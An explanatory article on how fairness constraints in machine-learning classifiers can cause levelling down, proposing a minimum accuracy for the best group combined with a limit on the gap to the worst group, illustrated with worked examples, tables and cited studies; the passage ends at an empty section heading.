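# Fairness constraints that set a minimum accuracy for the best group and limit the gap to the worst group

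## Why closing an accuracy gap can leave people worse off

A classifier is a computer model that assigns each case one of a fixed set of labels, such as "ill" or "healthy". Developers train it on cases with known answers, usually to get as many right as possible, but a model that gets most cases right can still work much better for some people than for others. Researchers in algorithmic fairness look for such differences between protected groups, which are groups defined by an attribute, such as race, sex, age or disability, on which the law restricts discrimination. A group's accuracy is the share of its members the model labels correctly. The gap is the best group's accuracy minus the worst group's, in percentage points.

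A developer can narrow the accuracy gap between groups by making the model more accurate for the worst group or less accurate for the best one, and the size of the gap does not show which happened. To guard against the second, the developer can set a minimum accuracy for the best group as well as a limit on the gap between it and the worst group.

An invented example makes the quantities concrete. A classifier screens 1,000 people in each of two groups for a disease, and in each group 200 people have it. A confusion matrix counts the outcomes by true condition and predicted label:

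| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Ill, flagged | 180 | 140 |
| Ill, missed | 20 | 60 |
| Healthy, flagged | 40 | 80 |
| Healthy, cleared | 760 | 720 |

The classifier is correct for 940 of the 1,000 people in group A and 860 of the 1,000 in group B, so its accuracy is 94% for A and 86% for B, a gap of 8 percentage points.

The accuracy gap is easy to confuse with two other kinds of gap. Demographic parity compares selection rates, the share of each group that gets the positive label, whether or not the label is correct. The classifier flags 220 people in each group, so demographic parity holds exactly despite the 8-point accuracy gap. Equalised odds requires the groups to have the same true positive rate (the share of ill people the classifier flags, also called recall) and the same false positive rate (the share of healthy people it flags). Here recall is 90% against 70% and the false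 positive rate is 5% against 10%, so equalised odds fails. Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, therefore treat accuracy parity as a separate criterion. Accuracy parity can also miss differences between groups, since a classifier could make 140 errors in each group, all missed illnesses in one and all false alarms in the other, and the accuracy gap would be zero.

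### How levelling down comes about

Suppose a regulator now demands equal accuracy in the two groups. A developer could meet this demand by reversing 80 of the correct predictions in group A. Both groups would then have 86% accuracy, but nobody in group B would be better off. This is called levelling down, which means narrowing a gap by making the better-served group worse off without benefiting the other. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) explain in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* why ordinary fairness methods tend to produce this result even when developers don't intend it.

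Their explanation starts from the fact that very different classifiers can satisfy the same parity measure. Demographic parity holds if the classifier flags everybody, nobody, or 22% of each group. Equal recall holds at any shared level of recall, however low. Developers therefore need another criterion to choose a model, and in practice they take the most accurate one that satisfies the parity requirement.

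Classifiers usually attach a confidence score to each label. The more confident the classifier is in a label, the more expected accuracy falls when that label is reversed, and for a label that was barely more likely right than wrong the loss is almost zero. Bringing two groups' rates together with the least loss of accuracy therefore means reversing doubtful labels in both groups, which raises the lower rate and lowers the higher one. Closing the gap only by raising the lower rate would mean reversing labels that are much more likely to be correct.

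A small calculation, not taken from their paper, illustrates the incentive. Assume that the scores are accurate probabilities, that the cut-off is 0.5, and that near the cut-off each group has 10 people at every hundredth of a point. Parity requires closing a difference of 100 positive labels. Adding all 100 in the group with fewer positive labels moves its cut-off to 0.40 and results in about 10 fewer correct predictions. Adding 50 there and removing 50 in the other group moves the cut-offs to 0.45 and 0.55 and results in about 5 fewer. An optimiser that maximises only accuracy will choose the second option, taking positive labels away from 50 people to avoid about 5 additional errors.

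When accuracy is itself the quantity to equalise, the incentive should be stronger still. The baseline model, trained for accuracy alone, may already be about as accurate on the worst group as the data allow. Reversing more of that group's labels then only lowers its accuracy further, and the one open road to equality runs through the best group. (If the two groups compete for the capacity of a small model, a real trade between them remains possible.)

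Mittelstadt and colleagues illustrate the harm with an imaginary system that predicts lung cancer and has lower recall for Black patients than for white patients. They compare recall rather than accuracy because a missed cancer does far more damage than an unnecessary scan. The developers first change the least certain "low risk" predictions for Black patients to "high risk". This catches more cancers but causes more false alarms, and the developers continue until the loss of accuracy becomes unacceptable. Some gap in recall probably remains. The developers could stop there, but many group fairness methods in effect also change some white patients' predictions from "high risk" to "low risk" until recall is equal for both groups. This last step finds no additional cancers in Black patients and leaves some white patients without follow-up care.

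The same authors also ran the introductory example of Fairlearn, a widely used fairness toolkit, on census data, enforcing three different parity measures in turn. Each time, the disadvantaged group's rate rose and the advantaged group's fell. They caution that this pattern does not prove the fall was unnecessary. Their later comparison on the same dataset is better evidence that the loss to men under the standard method was avoidable. They equalised the rates at which men and women received positive decisions without lowering the rate for men, though this reduced overall accuracy more than the standard method did. Standard reports would have hidden these changes because they tend to give only the difference between the groups' rates, not the rates themselves.

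Whether levelling down is ever right depends on whether equality has value apart from its effects on people. A strict egalitarian holds that it does, and can accept an equal outcome that benefits no one. Courts have sometimes accepted such outcomes too. After an order to desegregate its swimming pools, the city of Jackson, Mississippi closed them, and in 1971 the US Supreme Court let the closure stand. Mittelstadt and colleagues see a better case for levelling down where a good is scarce and an entrenched advantage keeps others from it, as with funding for college athletics. They also see a better case where levelling down is a temporary tactic to force a developer to fix a model. Neither case fits routine medical prediction well. The first depends on scarcity, but diagnosing one patient correctly does not prevent another from being diagnosed correctly.

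### What happened in deep image classifiers

The early evidence from deep learning is worse than the cancer example, in which the disadvantaged group at least gained something before the levelling began. In *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022) compared several fairness methods with unconstrained models of the same design. They used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with labels such as "smiling" and "eyeglasses", and the groups were people whom the dataset's annotators had marked as male or not male. The methods included reweighting the training examples, using adversarial training to remove group information from the network's internal representation, adding synthetic images, directly penalising the difference in true positive rates, and FairMixup, which applies its penalty along interpolations between the groups.

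The table gives averages over 13 labels, before and after each method; the accuracy gaps follow by subtraction.

| Method | Best group's accuracy (%) | Worst group's accuracy (%) | Accuracy gap (points) | True-positive-rate gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | 93.66 → 93.35 | 89.52 → 89.06 | 4.14 → 4.29 | 15.20 → 7.67 |
| Domain discriminative training | 93.66 → 93.69 | 89.52 → 89.39 | 4.14 → 4.30 | 15.20 → 15.08 |
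| Domain independent training | 93.66 → 93.04 | 89.52 → 88.93 | 4.14 → 4.11 | 15.20 → 9.56 |
| Adversarial training | 93.66 → 93.15 | 89.52 → 88.08 | 4.14 → 5.07 | 15.20 → 18.87 |
| Synthetic images | 94.46 → 94.03 | 90.14 → 89.85 | 4.32 → 4.18 | 12.54 → 9.11 |
| Direct penalty | 94.46 → 94.42 | 90.14 → 87.86 | 4.32 → 6.56 | 12.54 → 3.77 |
| FairMixup | 93.85 → 90.42 | 91.44 → 86.36 | 2.41 → 4.06 | 7.97 → 3.58 |

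All seven methods lowered the worst group's accuracy, and all but one lowered the best group's, even though the researchers picked the model with the highest worst-group accuracy from each training run. Several of the changes are under half a point and have no error bars, so individually they are weak evidence. The changes from FairMixup and the direct penalty are larger. FairMixup more than halved the gap in true positive rates by cutting the rates themselves from about 81% and 73% to about 48% and 44%. The resulting model counts as fairer by the usual measure, although it misses more than half of the positive cases in both groups.

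Zietlow and colleagues describe a general pattern in which every group does worse and the best group loses the most. The accuracies do not really support the second claim. In five of the seven comparisons, the worst group lost more accuracy than the best group, so the accuracy gap grew, even though the true-positive-rate gap shrank in most of those five.

Their explanation turns on how closely large networks fit their training data. They split a group's expected error into label noise *N*, bias *B* (error that remains because the model cannot fit the pattern) and variance *V* (extra error on new cases, because the model depends on the particular examples it saw). Leaving out some weighting factors, the unfairness between groups A and B is then

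|(*N*_A + *B*_A + *V*_A) − (*N*_B + *B*_B + *V*_B)|.

In a simple model, most of the error comes from noise and bias. Both show up as errors on the training data, so a constraint applied there has errors to correct. A deep image classifier gets nearly every training image right, so noise and bias are close to zero for both groups and the model already satisfies a constraint on training accuracy. The remaining gap on new images is roughly |*V*_A − *V*_B|, a difference in generalisation that the training errors do not show.

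Most of these methods may have narrowed the gap they measured by making the classifier worse. A random or constant classifier satisfies equalised odds perfectly, so anything that damages the model can move it in that direction. The paper suggests that some penalties act like noise injected into training, which is plausible, though its experiments do not isolate this effect. Its own remedy was to generate varied synthetic images so that the network would generalise better. This raised the worst group's accuracy slightly, from 90.14% to 90.36%, and the true-positive-rate gap widened.

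These experiments date from 2022 and used one dataset, and poor tuning might explain their results. In their February 2026 benchmark, Tan and colleagues carefully tuned a baseline model on each of seven image datasets and searched for good settings for 13 other methods, using more than 10,000 hours of processor time. One of these methods, GapReg, adds a penalty on group disparities to the training objective. On test data, it left both the best and worst groups worse off than the baseline did on five of the seven datasets. On CelebA, it narrowed the accuracy gap from 6.76 to 5.90 points, but accuracy fell from 83.76% to 83.17% for the worst group and from about 90.5% to 89.1% for the best.

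RandAugment randomly distorts training images and has no fairness term. It harmed neither group on any of the seven datasets, but the accuracy gap was wider than the baseline's on five of them.

### Levelling down outside the image benchmarks

The same pattern appears in medical imaging. *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (Zhang, 2022) tested nine methods and found that the ones that equalised performance between groups did so by making it worse for every group.

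The problem also occurs in simple models. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, used mainly logistic regression on four prediction tasks built from US census data. One method, which picked a separate cut-off for each group to satisfy equalised odds, lowered accuracy by 13.3 points both for the whole population and for the worst-off combination of race and sex. Part of that loss reflects the choice of measure: when positive and negative cases count equally, the losses shrink to 5.7 and 3.2 points respectively. Equalised odds requires the same error rates for every group, and those rates must be attainable for the group that is hardest to predict, so predictions for the other groups get worse to match.

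Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, found a similar effect with exposure to ads instead of accuracy. Under a 2022 settlement with the US Department of Justice, Meta must keep the demographic make-up of the audience for most housing ads close to that of the eligible users. The settlement does not require Meta to maintain the number of people the ads reach. The researchers ran 36 pairs of identical ads, with and without Meta's correction. The correction brought the audiences closer to the target but cut average reach by 9.82%. The researchers examined six pairs by group, and in four of them both groups saw fewer ads. The exact percentages deserve some caution because the ads were small, at $20 each, and the two versions ran on different audiences.

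A fairness rule can also cause harm by changing the accuracy a firm aims for before it trains a model. Luan, Singh and Dai (2026), in *AI Model Design and Physician Liability*, analyse a firm that sells a diagnostic model and pays more to improve accuracy for a disadvantaged group. If the firm must deliver equal accuracy, in many cases it lowers accuracy substantially for the advantaged group and raises it only modestly for the other. Physicians who earn money from using the model may then use it where they should not, and both groups can end up worse off. The result is theoretical and doesn't establish how often this happens, but it shows that patients in the worst group may not benefit even when the model becomes more accurate for them.

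### Requiring a minimum as well as a small gap

When the equalised-odds method narrowed a race or sex gap in Tomar's audit, overall accuracy stayed within one point of the baseline model's in only 1.7% of cases. A simple limit on lost accuracy would have ruled out nearly all the others. For advertising, Imana and colleagues recommend an equivalent rule that the number of times people see an ad must not fall. Mittelstadt and colleagues would replace equality with "minimum rate constraints", which set a minimum standard for every group. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) keeps equality but adds a baseline threshold for each group, which prevents any levelling down of the better-off group.

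A simpler version of the same idea sets a minimum accuracy for the best group and limits the gap to the worst group. In the screening example, suppose the minimum is 92% and the gap limit is 5 points. The original classifier, at 94% and 86%, fails because its gap is 8 points. The levelled-down classifier, at 86% in both groups, has no gap but falls below the minimum. A classifier that reaches 93% in group A and 89% in group B passes, but only because its predictions for group B have improved.

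## Writing the two constraints down

Let A_g(f) stand for the accuracy of a model f on group g. With a floor τ (tau) and a gap limit δ (delta), the model has to satisfy two conditions:

max_g A_g(f) ≥ τ

max_g A_g(f) − min_g A_g(f) ≤ δ

Here "max_g" means the largest value over all groups (the best group's accuracy), and "min_g" means the smallest (the worst group's accuracy).

No published paper seems to state exactly this pair. *Fair Without Leveling Down* (Maheshwari, Bellet and colleagues, 2023) comes closest. It compares a model whose recall is 50% for the worst group and 60% for the best with one that reaches 65% and 95%. Differential fairness, a common measure based only on the ratio between the two groups, scores the 50/60 model as fairer, although the other is better for both groups. The paper's own measure is a weighted average of the worst group's error and a term for the difference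 between the groups. It scores the 65/95 model as fairer only when the worst group's error carries more than 81% of the weight. A narrow gap can make up for poor accuracy in an average like this, but not under two separate constraints.

*OxEnsemble* (2025) considers another similar pair of constraints for ensembles, which combine the predictions of several models. The constraints limit the differences between groups and set a minimum recall for each group. They reinforce each other in this setting because the ensemble's largest possible gap between groups shrinks as the groups' losses fall.

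In a hypothetical example of the two constraints, a developer has five candidate models for a population split 80% to 20% between two groups. Model 1 is the baseline.

| Model | Larger group's accuracy (%) | Smaller group's accuracy (%) | Gap (points) | Overall accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93 | 80 | 13 | 90.4 |
| 2 | 92 | 83 | 9 | 90.2 |
| 3 | 91 | 86 | 5 | 90.0 |
| 4 | 87 | 84 | 3 | 86.4 |
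| 5 | 80 | 79 | 1 | 79.8 |

With τ = 90 and δ = 5, only model 3 passes. Models 1 and 2 exceed the gap limit, and models 4 and 5 fall below the minimum accuracy.

### What the pair guarantees

The worst group's accuracy is the best group's accuracy minus the gap. Since the best group's accuracy is at least τ and the gap is at most δ,

min_g A_g(f) ≥ τ − δ.

With τ = 90 and δ = 5, no group's accuracy can fall below 85%. This guarantee requires both constraints. The floor alone would allow any accuracy for the worst group, and the gap limit alone would allow a model that is right 10% of the time in both groups. The guarantee can't be higher than τ − δ, because a model with accuracies of exactly 90% and 85% satisfies both constraints.

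The two constraints also set a minimum for overall accuracy. If the best group makes up a share p of the population, the remaining 1 − p belong to groups whose accuracy is at most δ lower, so overall accuracy is at least τ − (1 − p)δ. In the example, this minimum is 89% when the larger group is the best one.

Requiring an accuracy of at least τ − δ from every group would be a weaker constraint. A model at 86% in both groups would meet an 85% minimum but fail the 90% floor for the best group, and a model at 97% and 86% would meet the minimum but have an 11-point gap, which exceeds the 5-point limit. *Alpha and Prejudice* (2024) points out that no group can be more than 100% accurate, so the gap is never larger than 100 minus the worst group's accuracy. A minimum for every group would therefore have to reach 95% to enforce a 5-point gap limit by itself.

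Some papers, such as *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* (2025), write the gap limit for each pair of groups: |A_g(f) − A_h(f)| ≤ δ for all groups g and h. This is the same condition, because if the highest and lowest accuracies are within δ of each other, every pair is. Fairlearn reports the relevant quantities as `group_max`, `group_min`, `difference` and `ratio`, but its `difference` function can also compare each group with the overall figure. For model 3, that option gives a gap of 4 points instead of 5.

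The two constraints don't conflict with accuracy in principle, because a classifier that is always right meets any accuracy floor and has no gap between groups. Requiring equal selection rates can conflict with accuracy, because a perfectly accurate classifier's selection rates differ whenever the groups' base rates do. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) notes that such a classifier selects more people from the group with more true positives. If no available model satisfies both accuracy constraints, the obstacle lies in the data, the kind of model or the training method.

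### Ratios and baselines

The gap limit can also take the form of a ratio. *Characterizing Intersectional Group Fairness with Worst-Case Comparisons* (2021) divides the lowest value among all subgroups by the highest. For accuracy, the constraint would be

min_g A_g(f) ≥ ρ · max_g A_g(f),

with ρ (rho) between 0 and 1. Together with the floor, it guarantees every group an accuracy of at least ρτ. With τ = 90 and ρ = 0.94, that is 84.6%.

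Yeh, Metevier and colleagues (2024) show in *Analyzing the Relationship Between Difference and Ratio-Based Fairness Metrics* that one minus the ratio equals the gap divided by the best group's value. For model 3, this is 5/91, or about 5.5%. They recommend ratios unless the application gives a reason to prefer differences, because a small difference can correspond to a large ratio. For example, false positive rates of 1% and 2% differ by only one point, but the second is twice the first.

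This argument is much weaker for accuracy when the floor is high. If the best group's accuracy is between 90% and 100%, a 5-point gap always puts the worst group's accuracy 5% to 5.6% lower in relative terms. Yeh and colleagues' own experiment supports this. Across 1.5 million random logistic regression models in each setting, differences and ratios lay close to a straight line for accuracy but spread widely for false positive and false negative rates. A developer would learn more from a ratio of error rates, since accuracies of 98% and 96% look almost equal even though the worst group's error rate is twice the best group's.

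The floor can also depend on the baseline model, f₀:

max_g A_g(f) ≥ max_g A_g(f₀) − ε

In the example, ε = 3 gives a floor of 90%. Other versions set the limit as a proportion of the baseline's result. In one version of the problem in *Yielding Fairness*, Tavory, Bar and colleagues (2026) require a new policy for blocking risky payments to prevent at least a fixed fraction of the losses that the baseline prevents. In *Fairness Constraints*, Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2017) let the training loss, which training minimises, exceed the baseline's by at most a fixed fraction.

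The choice between these forms matters when accuracy is much higher than the error rate. If accuracy is 93%, a 3% relative decrease in accuracy allows it to fall to 90.2%, while a 3% relative increase in the 7% error rate allows accuracy to fall only to 92.8%.

A limit relative to the baseline may not guarantee a minimum accuracy. *Balancing Act* (2023) compares neural networks before and after many of their connections are removed, and requires each group's loss of accuracy to be no more than the overall loss plus a tolerance. In the example, moving from model 1 to model 5 lowers accuracy by 10.6 points overall and 13 points for the larger group, so a tolerance of 2.4 points would allow model 5. The rule keeps any group from losing much more accuracy than the average, but it doesn't limit the average loss.

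The same paper limits only excess losses. Limiting excess gains too would control disparities better, but it made the set of acceptable models small compared with the uncertainty in measuring group accuracies. A high floor combined with a tight gap limit could cause the same problem. For example, with τ = 90 and δ = 4, none of the five models passes.

### Three problems that use the floor

The constraints rule models out, but a developer still needs an objective to choose among the rest. Three problems are easy to confuse:

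- Maximise overall accuracy, subject to the floor and the gap limit.
- Minimise the gap, subject to the floor.
- Maximise the worst group's accuracy, subject to the floor.

Celis, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Classification with Fairness Constraints*, minimise error subject to a minimum ratio between the worst and best groups, but set no floor on the best group's accuracy. Zafar and colleagues also begin by minimising error under a fairness constraint, then reverse the problem and minimise disparity subject to a limit on loss. They do this because of the "business necessity" clause in US discrimination law, under which an employer may justify some disparity by the need for performance but must keep it as small as that performance allows. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) uses the same reversed form to help auditors check whether a model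 with similar performance could have had a smaller disparity. Like Zafar and colleagues' version, it limits the overall loss rather than the best group's loss.

Maximising the worst group's accuracy is a form of minimax fairness. *Minimax Group Fairness* (Diana, Gill and colleagues, 2020) defines this as minimising the largest group loss instead of making the losses equal. Requiring a minimum accuracy for the best group adds a constraint to their problem.

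The choice of objective changes which of the five models wins:

| Objective | No floor | τ = 85 | τ = 90 | τ = 92 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise overall accuracy, with δ = 5 | Model 3 | Model 3 | Model 3 | None passes |
| Minimise the gap | Model 5 | Model 4 | Model 3 | Model 2 |
| Maximise worst-group accuracy | Model 3 | Model 3 | Model 3 | Model 2 |

Minimising the gap with no floor selects model 5, which is worse than the baseline for both groups. A floor of 90% prevents this and selects model 3, which gives the groups 91% and 86% accuracy. A floor of 85% is too low. It selects model 4, at 87% and 84%, because the gap is 2 points smaller than model 3's, even though both groups get lower accuracy.

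The floor limits levelling down but doesn't prevent it. The best group's accuracy can still fall from its baseline to τ, a drop of up to 8 points when the floor is 85%.

The fix is to choose the model with the highest worst-group accuracy among those that meet the constraints, and to break ties by the other groups' accuracy. With τ = 85 and δ = 5, models 3 and 4 both pass, and this rule selects model 3. No other passing model can be more accurate for every group, because its worst-group accuracy would be higher and the rule would have selected it.

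In *M²FGB*, Pereira, Valdrighi and Raimundo (2025) prove a related result, that a model with the best possible worst-group result is at least as good for every group as any model that gives all groups equal results. They credit the proof to earlier work by Martinez and colleagues. For example, if some model is 84% accurate for every group, the model that maximises worst-group accuracy must be at least 84% accurate for its worst group, and so for every other group too. The argument still holds under the floor and gap limit, provided the equal-accuracy model meets the floor.

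The tie-break is needed because worst-group accuracy alone can't distinguish a model with group accuracies of 91% and 86% from one with 88% and 86%. Pereira and colleagues break the tie by keeping the average loss over all people in the objective, alongside the worst group's loss.

The repair works only among models that satisfy both constraints. With τ = 85 and δ = 4, the gap limit excludes model 3, and model 4 is chosen under any objective. Before accepting a model, a developer should check whether one that failed only the gap limit would have been better for every group. If so, the gap limit is causing the levelling down, and changing the objective won't help.

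In *Hiding a Gap Does Not Close It*, a study of software that chooses exercises for students, Hounzinhin, Ratnani and El Akri (2026) use a stricter definition of levelling down. They count any change that narrows the gap and lowers the average outcome of any group, even if another group gains. Replacing model 1 with model 3 would therefore count, because the larger group loses 2 points while the smaller one gains 6. Preventing this would take stricter floors, with each group's set at its baseline accuracy. Only model 1 would pass, and the 13-point gap would remain. In their simulated tutor, floors on each group's knowledge did allow the gap to narrow without levelling down, but there the software could direct extra help to the students who were behind.

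### When the best group changes

The floor applies to whichever group is best under the new model, even if a different group was best under the baseline. Suppose model 6 is 85% accurate for the larger group and 90% accurate for the smaller one. It passes with τ = 90 and δ = 5 because its best group reaches 90% and its gap is 5 points. But the larger group has lost 8 points compared with the baseline, and overall accuracy has fallen to 86%. The two constraints guarantee the original best group an accuracy of only τ − δ, the same as every other group.

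A reversal this large is unlikely when two groups start 13 points apart, but it is more likely when several groups have similar accuracies. Suppose four groups have accuracies of 93%, 92%, 88% and 85%, and the floor is 92%. The 93% group could drop to 85% without breaking the floor, because the 92% group would then be the best and would still meet it. The gap would shrink from 8 points to 7, though no group's accuracy would have improved.

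Tomar's audit suggests that such changes in rank are common when the groups are combinations of race and sex. When the method that sets a separate cut-off for each group was used, the worst-off group changed in an estimated 71% to 76% of cases. Much of this was probably instability rather than an effect of the method, since retraining the ordinary model with a different random seed changed the worst-off group in an estimated 53% to 64% of cases. These figures are for the worst group, but the best group may change just as easily where several groups are close together.

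Naming a reference group r in advance solves the problem:

A_r(f) ≥ τ

If the larger group is the reference group, model 6 fails because its 85% accuracy on that group is below the floor. The constraints still guarantee every group an accuracy of at least τ − δ, because the best group is at least as accurate as the reference group.

Weber, Metevier and colleagues (2022), in *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees*, set a floor of this kind for a bank. Average savings among applicants from a named disadvantaged group must not fall below the average under the previous lending model, and the bank can add a similar constraint for any other group. The formula is the same whether the named group is the best-served or the worst-served.

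Group order also matters when the objective is to minimise the gap. If a developer defines the gap as the larger group's accuracy minus the smaller group's, model 6 has a gap of −5, and minimising the gap would select it over a model with equal accuracy for both groups. The gap has to be an absolute difference, or the maximum accuracy minus the minimum.

### Why the floor makes the search harder

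With two groups, the condition max_g A_g(f) ≥ τ means that accuracy reaches τ on group 1 or group 2. This "or" makes the set of acceptable models non-convex, so a mixture of two acceptable models can be unacceptable.

A developer can mix two models by tossing a coin for each person to choose which one makes the prediction. Celis and colleagues show that error and many group measures, including accuracy, are linear in such randomised classifiers, so the mixture's accuracy for each group is the average of the two models' accuracies. Models 3 and 6 both pass with τ = 90 and δ = 5. An equal mixture has no gap but fails because it is only 88% accurate for both groups, below the 90% minimum for the best group.

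The other conditions don't have this problem. If two models both give the reference group at least 90% accuracy, so does any mixture of them. If both keep every pair of groups within 5 points, their mixtures do too. A ratio limit on accuracy also avoids the problem, because it requires A_g(f) ≥ ρA_h(f) for every pair, and each of these conditions is linear. Ratio limits can be non-convex for measures such as precision, the share of positive predictions that are correct, because the number of positive predictions depends on the classifier.

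Non-convexity matters because many optimisation methods work by improving or averaging solutions step by step. On a non-convex set they can stop at a solution that is only the best in its neighbourhood, or average their way to one that breaks the floor. The remedy is to solve a separate problem for each group:

1. Choose one group as the reference group and require A_r(f) ≥ τ.
2. Keep the gap limit and the objective unchanged, and solve the problem.
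3. Repeat with each of the other groups as the reference group.
4. Compare the solutions and keep the one with the best value of the objective.

This includes every model that meets the original floor, because such a model has at least one group at or above τ and is therefore allowed in that group's problem. It also adds no models that the original constraints exclude. With τ = 90, δ = 5 and overall accuracy as the objective, the best allowed model among models 1 to 6 is model 3 when the larger group is the reference group and model 6 when the smaller one is. Model 3 is the final choice because its overall accuracy is 90%, compared with 86% for model 6. With k groups there are k problems to solve, but a developer who has named the reference group in advance needs to solve only one.

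Celis and colleagues use a similar approach for ratio limits in general. They don't know in advance how well the worst group will do, so they divide the possible values into small steps. For each step they solve an easier problem with fixed lower and upper bounds on every group, and they keep the solution with the smallest error. A ratio of 0.94 and steps of 0.01 would mean solving 94 of these problems, and the result could miss the required ratio slightly, by an amount that depends on the step size.

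A developer choosing from a short list of finished models needs none of this, since each model can be checked directly. *Selection of the Best Policy under Fairness Constraints for Subpopulations* (2026) studies this kind of choice when each candidate's true performance is uncertain. It starts with a floor for every subgroup and then allows any closed set of acceptable results, convex or not, which would include the set defined by the two constraints here. But its analysis requires the best candidate to lie strictly inside that set. Model 3 has a gap of exactly 5 points, which puts it on the boundary when δ = 5, so even a very large test sample might not settle whether it passes.

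## Which accuracy the floor should protect

A floor on the best group's accuracy is one of several ways to rule out levelled-down models. A developer could instead set a minimum accuracy for every group, require each group's accuracy to be at least as high as under the baseline model f₀, or set a minimum for overall accuracy across the population. In the table, p_g is group g's share of the population.

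| Where the floor applies | Condition | What it guarantees | What it still permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best group | max_g A_g(f) ≥ τ | At least one group reaches τ | Any accuracy at all for the other groups |
| Every group | min_g A_g(f) ≥ τ | All groups reach τ | Losses down to τ for groups that start above it |
| Each group's baseline | A_g(f) ≥ A_g(f₀) for every g | No group loses accuracy | The baseline's gap, or a wider one |
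| Whole population | Σ_g p_g A_g(f) ≥ τ | Average accuracy reaches τ | Very low accuracy for a small group |

A 90% minimum for every group guarantees at least 90% overall, because overall accuracy is a weighted average of the groups' accuracies. A 90% minimum overall guarantees at least 90% for the best group, because the highest value can't be below the average. The reverse is not true in either case, so a minimum for the best group is the easiest of the three to meet when all are set at the same level.

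The six models from the previous section show how the choices differ. Model 1 is the baseline, and the larger group makes up 80% of the population.

| Model | Larger and smaller group's accuracy (%) | Best group ≥ 90 | Every group ≥ 85 | Each group ≥ baseline | Overall ≥ 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93, 80 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 92, 83 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| 3 | 91, 86 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
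| 4 | 87, 84 | No | No | No | No |
| 5 | 80, 79 | No | No | No | No |
| 6 | 85, 90 | Yes | Yes | No | No |

All four floors exclude models 4 and 5. They disagree about how much the larger group may lose for the smaller group's sake.

### A minimum for every group

*Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints* (2018) proposes a "minimum accuracy" constraint, which requires every group to reach a preset level of accuracy. The paper's reason is that when some groups are much easier to classify than others, requiring equal accuracy across groups may leave only a useless classifier, such as one that guesses at random.

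Agarwal, Dudík and Wu (2019), in *Fair Regression*, apply the idea to numerical predictions such as risk scores, which can be slightly or badly wrong. They measure the size of each error with a loss function ℓ and require the average loss in every group g to stay at or below a limit ζ (zeta):

E[ℓ(y, f(x)) | g] ≤ ζ

Here y is the true value, f(x) is the prediction and E is the average. Agarwal and colleagues call this condition bounded group loss. If the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, the average loss is the group's error rate, and the condition sets a minimum accuracy of 1 − ζ. They also allow a different limit for each group.

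Worsening one group's predictions to match another's does not help a model satisfy bounded group loss. If no model brings a group's loss below ζ, the developer needs more data on that group or more informative features. The paper's experiments test statistical parity instead, so its support for bounded group loss is theoretical.

The minimum rate constraints that Mittelstadt and colleagues propose have the same form but apply to whichever rate matters most, such as recall, precision or the selection rate. They worked through two cases on the Adult dataset, US census records used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. In each case they gave the groups separate cut-offs and varied these to produce many classifiers. They discarded any classifier that another one beat on both accuracy and fairness.

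In one case, which used selection rates, the advantaged group's rate kept falling as the researchers pushed the two groups' rates closer together. When they instead raised a minimum for both groups, the disadvantaged group's rate rose until it matched the other group's, which didn't fall, and then both rose together. The pattern was the same but noisier in the other case, which used the true negative rate, here the share of lower earners whom the classifier labels correctly.

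Accuracy fell because more than 75% of the people in the dataset have the negative label, so a classifier that selects nearly everyone is usually wrong. A partial version, which lost less accuracy, raised women's selection rate only to the level that the standard parity method had reached and left men's rate unchanged. It was more accurate than the parity method but closed only part of the gap.

The curves in both cases come from training data, which the researchers used because test data would have added noise. The result also may not carry over to accuracy. A developer can always raise a group's selection rate by giving more of its members the positive label, and recall then rises or stays the same. But changing labels raises accuracy only if it corrects more errors than it creates. The Adult cases show that a minimum can close a gap without levelling down, but they don't show that a minimum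 accuracy is achievable.

Groups that start above the minimum can still end up worse off. *OxonFair* (2024), which describes a fairness toolkit of that name, gives an example that requires recall of at least 0.7 for every group on a set of skin-disease images. It warns that with a minimum of 0.6, recall can fall for groups that stay above 0.6 if this raises accuracy. The toolkit has a separate option to force levelling up, which relies on measures such as recall moving in only one direction as the selection rate rises. The same option could not protect accuracy, which can move in either direction.

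Mittelstadt and colleagues accept more false alarms for disadvantaged groups on condition that someone pays for the extra follow-up. But when resources are fixed, some levelling down may be unavoidable, as *Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) points out. If a hospital can scan only 100 people, selecting more from one group means selecting fewer from another.

### A minimum for the whole population

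Zafar and colleagues protect the overall result by limiting the training loss L while they narrow the gap in selection rates:

L(θ) ≤ (1 + γ) L(θ*)

θ stands for the new classifier's parameters and θ* for the baseline's. The new classifier's total loss may not exceed the baseline's when γ (gamma) is 0, and may be up to 10% higher when γ is 0.1.

The limit applies to the total, so it doesn't control who bears the loss. The same paper includes a bank marketing example in which the task is to predict which of 41,188 clients will subscribe to a term deposit, and clients aged 25 to 60 are the protected group.

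When the researchers maximised accuracy under a fairness constraint, the only change was that some unprotected clients moved from the positive to the negative class. The classifier made this change because it reduced accuracy the least, but it didn't benefit any protected clients.

Their fine-grained version sets a limit for each person i:

L_i(θ) ≤ (1 + γ_i) L_i(θ*)

The experiments used this idea to ensure that every unprotected person the baseline classified as positive stayed positive. On both the bank data and the Adult data, the limit on total loss had moved unprotected people out of the positive class and protected people into it. The fine-grained version added people from both groups, but it was less accurate for the same ratio of selection rates.

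A minimum on overall accuracy works better alongside a gap limit. If overall accuracy is at least τ, the gap is at most δ and the worst group makes up a share q of the population, then the worst group's accuracy is at least τ − (1 − q)δ. With τ = 90, δ = 5 and q = 0.2, that is 86%, one point more than a best-group floor guarantees with the same numbers. The drawback is that overall accuracy depends on each group's share of the population. If the smaller group grew to half the population, model 3's overall accuracy would drop from 90% to 88.5%, even if its accuracy for each group stayed the same.

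### Each group's own baseline

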